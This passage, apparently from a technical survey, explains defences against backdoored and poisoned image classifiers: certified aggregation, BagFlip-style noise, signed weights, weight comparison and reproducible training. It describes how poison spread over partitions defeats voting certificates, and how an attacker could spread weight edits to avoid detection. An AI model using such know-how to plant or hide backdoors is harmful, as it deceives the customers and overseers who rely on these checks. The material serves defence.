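An aggregation defence doesn't guarantee that the classifier's answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes backdoors among the attacks these defences cover, but assumes that the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data. This assumption fails for adversarial examples, and would also fail for the tennis ball that fools untampered ImageNet classifiers.

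A certificate for the plain stop sign doesn't apply to the same sign with a sticker, because the models may vote differently on the two pictures. A customer who measures certificates only on ordinary test pictures therefore doesn't know how large they will be on triggered ones.

A prediction can have a large certificate and still be the class the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker spreads 250 poisoned pictures evenly over 50 parts of CIFAR-10. Each part then contains about five, and the 50 models trained on these parts might all learn the trigger. They would then vote 50 to 0 for the target class on a triggered picture, with a certificate of about 25 changes. That certificate would be correct, but it would not protect against an attacker who made 250 changes.

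### BagFlip and noise on the test input

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) provides a certificate that covers changes to the test input as well as to the training data. It trains many models on random samples of the data, with some features and labels randomly flipped, and also randomly flips features of the test input. If the noise is strong enough, a clean picture and a triggered one often look the same after flipping, so the models' votes can't differ much between them. The certificate holds when the attacker poisons a limited number of training examples and changes a limited number of features in the test input.

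*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows how the two kinds of protection add up when the defender combines partitioning with noise on the test input. Let the attacker change $R$ of $N$ parts, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the noisy clean picture and the noisy triggered one. In its simplest form, the bound says that no class can gain or lose more than

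$$\frac{R}{N}+\Big(1-\frac{R}{N}\Big)\delta$$

of the vote. With 150 votes against 60 out of 250, the lead is 36% of the vote, so the answer is safe if this expression is below 0.18. Without a trigger, $\delta=0$ and $R$ must again be less than 45. With $\delta=0.1$, $R$ can be at most 22.

Unfortunately, $\delta=0.1$ allows only a tiny trigger. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes can be at most $0.25\,\sigma$. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma=0.5$, the attacker could change one pixel by about an eighth of its range, but then no others.

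*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends BagFlip's approach to many kinds of noise. According to the paper, BagFlip can certify against wrongly labelled poison only if a feature has as many possible values as there are classes. In a test on handwritten ones and sevens, the new method certified over 45% of pictures when the attacker could poison 2% of the training data, or about 260 pictures. An earlier method that adds noise but doesn't sample the data certified nothing useful when the attacker could poison more than 0.5%.

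Those figures hold for changes of size 1 to both the poisoned training pictures and the test picture. A change of that size can turn one black pixel white, so the guarantee covers the smallest trigger in *BadNets*. It does not cover a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black corner, which has size 3. The method also requires 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Provenance

Provenance is a record of where a model came from and who has changed it since. Unlike the other defences, it doesn't depend on what a backdoor looks like.

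The simplest measure is a signature. The publisher computes a hash of the weights and signs it, and the customer checks the signature before loading the file. If someone edits the weights in between, as in the Lazarus attack, the check fails. Microsoft points out that attackers can tamper with a model's code as well as its weights, so the signature should cover both. A signature can't protect against changes to the copy in memory after the check.

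A signature doesn't help once the customer has fine-tuned the model herself, because legitimate updates also change the hash. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends instead comparing the weights of every saved version with those of the base model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a small number of weight vectors. An attacker who knows this could spread the changes more widely, so a broad pattern of change is weaker evidence against tampering than an exact hash match. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, says more generally that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

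Reproducible training can expose some backdoors planted by the original trainer, which signatures and comparison cannot. The trainer publishes the data, code, settings and random seed, and someone else repeats the training and checks that the weights match. This catches a trainer who secretly added poisoned data or edited the weights afterwards, but it can't detect poison in the published data. Repeating the training takes as much computation as the original, and reproducing the weights exactly takes care because processors that add numbers in a different order produce slightly different weights.

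Repeating the training with the same random numbers would reproduce a backdoor hidden in those numbers, like the one in the cosine network. The customer can prevent this kind of backdoor by supplying the seed and requiring a standard random number generator. If neither side trusts the other, each can commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and they can then combine the two numbers into the seed.

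### Which attackers each measure stops

| Measure | Attackers it can stop | Attackers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting answers by other queries | trainers, publishers and weight editors, if the true function is simple enough | all of them on ordinary image tasks |
| Fine-tuning and pruning | some who store the backdoor in the weights, without any guarantee | architecture designers, compiler authors, chip suppliers, and anyone whose trigger shares neurons with ordinary work |
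| Deep Partition Aggregation | contributors of a few training examples | contributors of many, and everyone who controls more than data |
| BagFlip and its successors | contributors of a few examples who use a very small trigger | the same, and contributors who use larger triggers |
| Signed weights and comparison | people who edit the weights after release | the original trainer, data contributors, compiler authors and chip suppliers |
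| Reproducible training | trainers who depart from the procedure they declare | data contributors, and authors of code or architectures used in both runs |
| Independent random numbers | trainers who tamper with the randomness | everyone else |

The right-hand side omits participants in federated learning only because few of these measures apply to them. The server never sees their data, so it cannot partition the examples or repeat the training. It could divide the participants into groups, train one model per group and combine the models' predictions by vote, with a similar loss of accuracy.

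A malicious original trainer is the hardest attacker to stop. The voting defences assume an honest trainer, and signatures only confirm that the backdoored model arrived intact. Repeating the training works if the trainer hands over everything that went into the model, which a company selling a proprietary classifier may refuse to do. A customer who can't get all of it can train her own model from scratch on data she has reason to trust. If that is too expensive, she can at least avoid relying on the classifier alone, for example by having the car check a speed-limit sign against a map before it accelerates.
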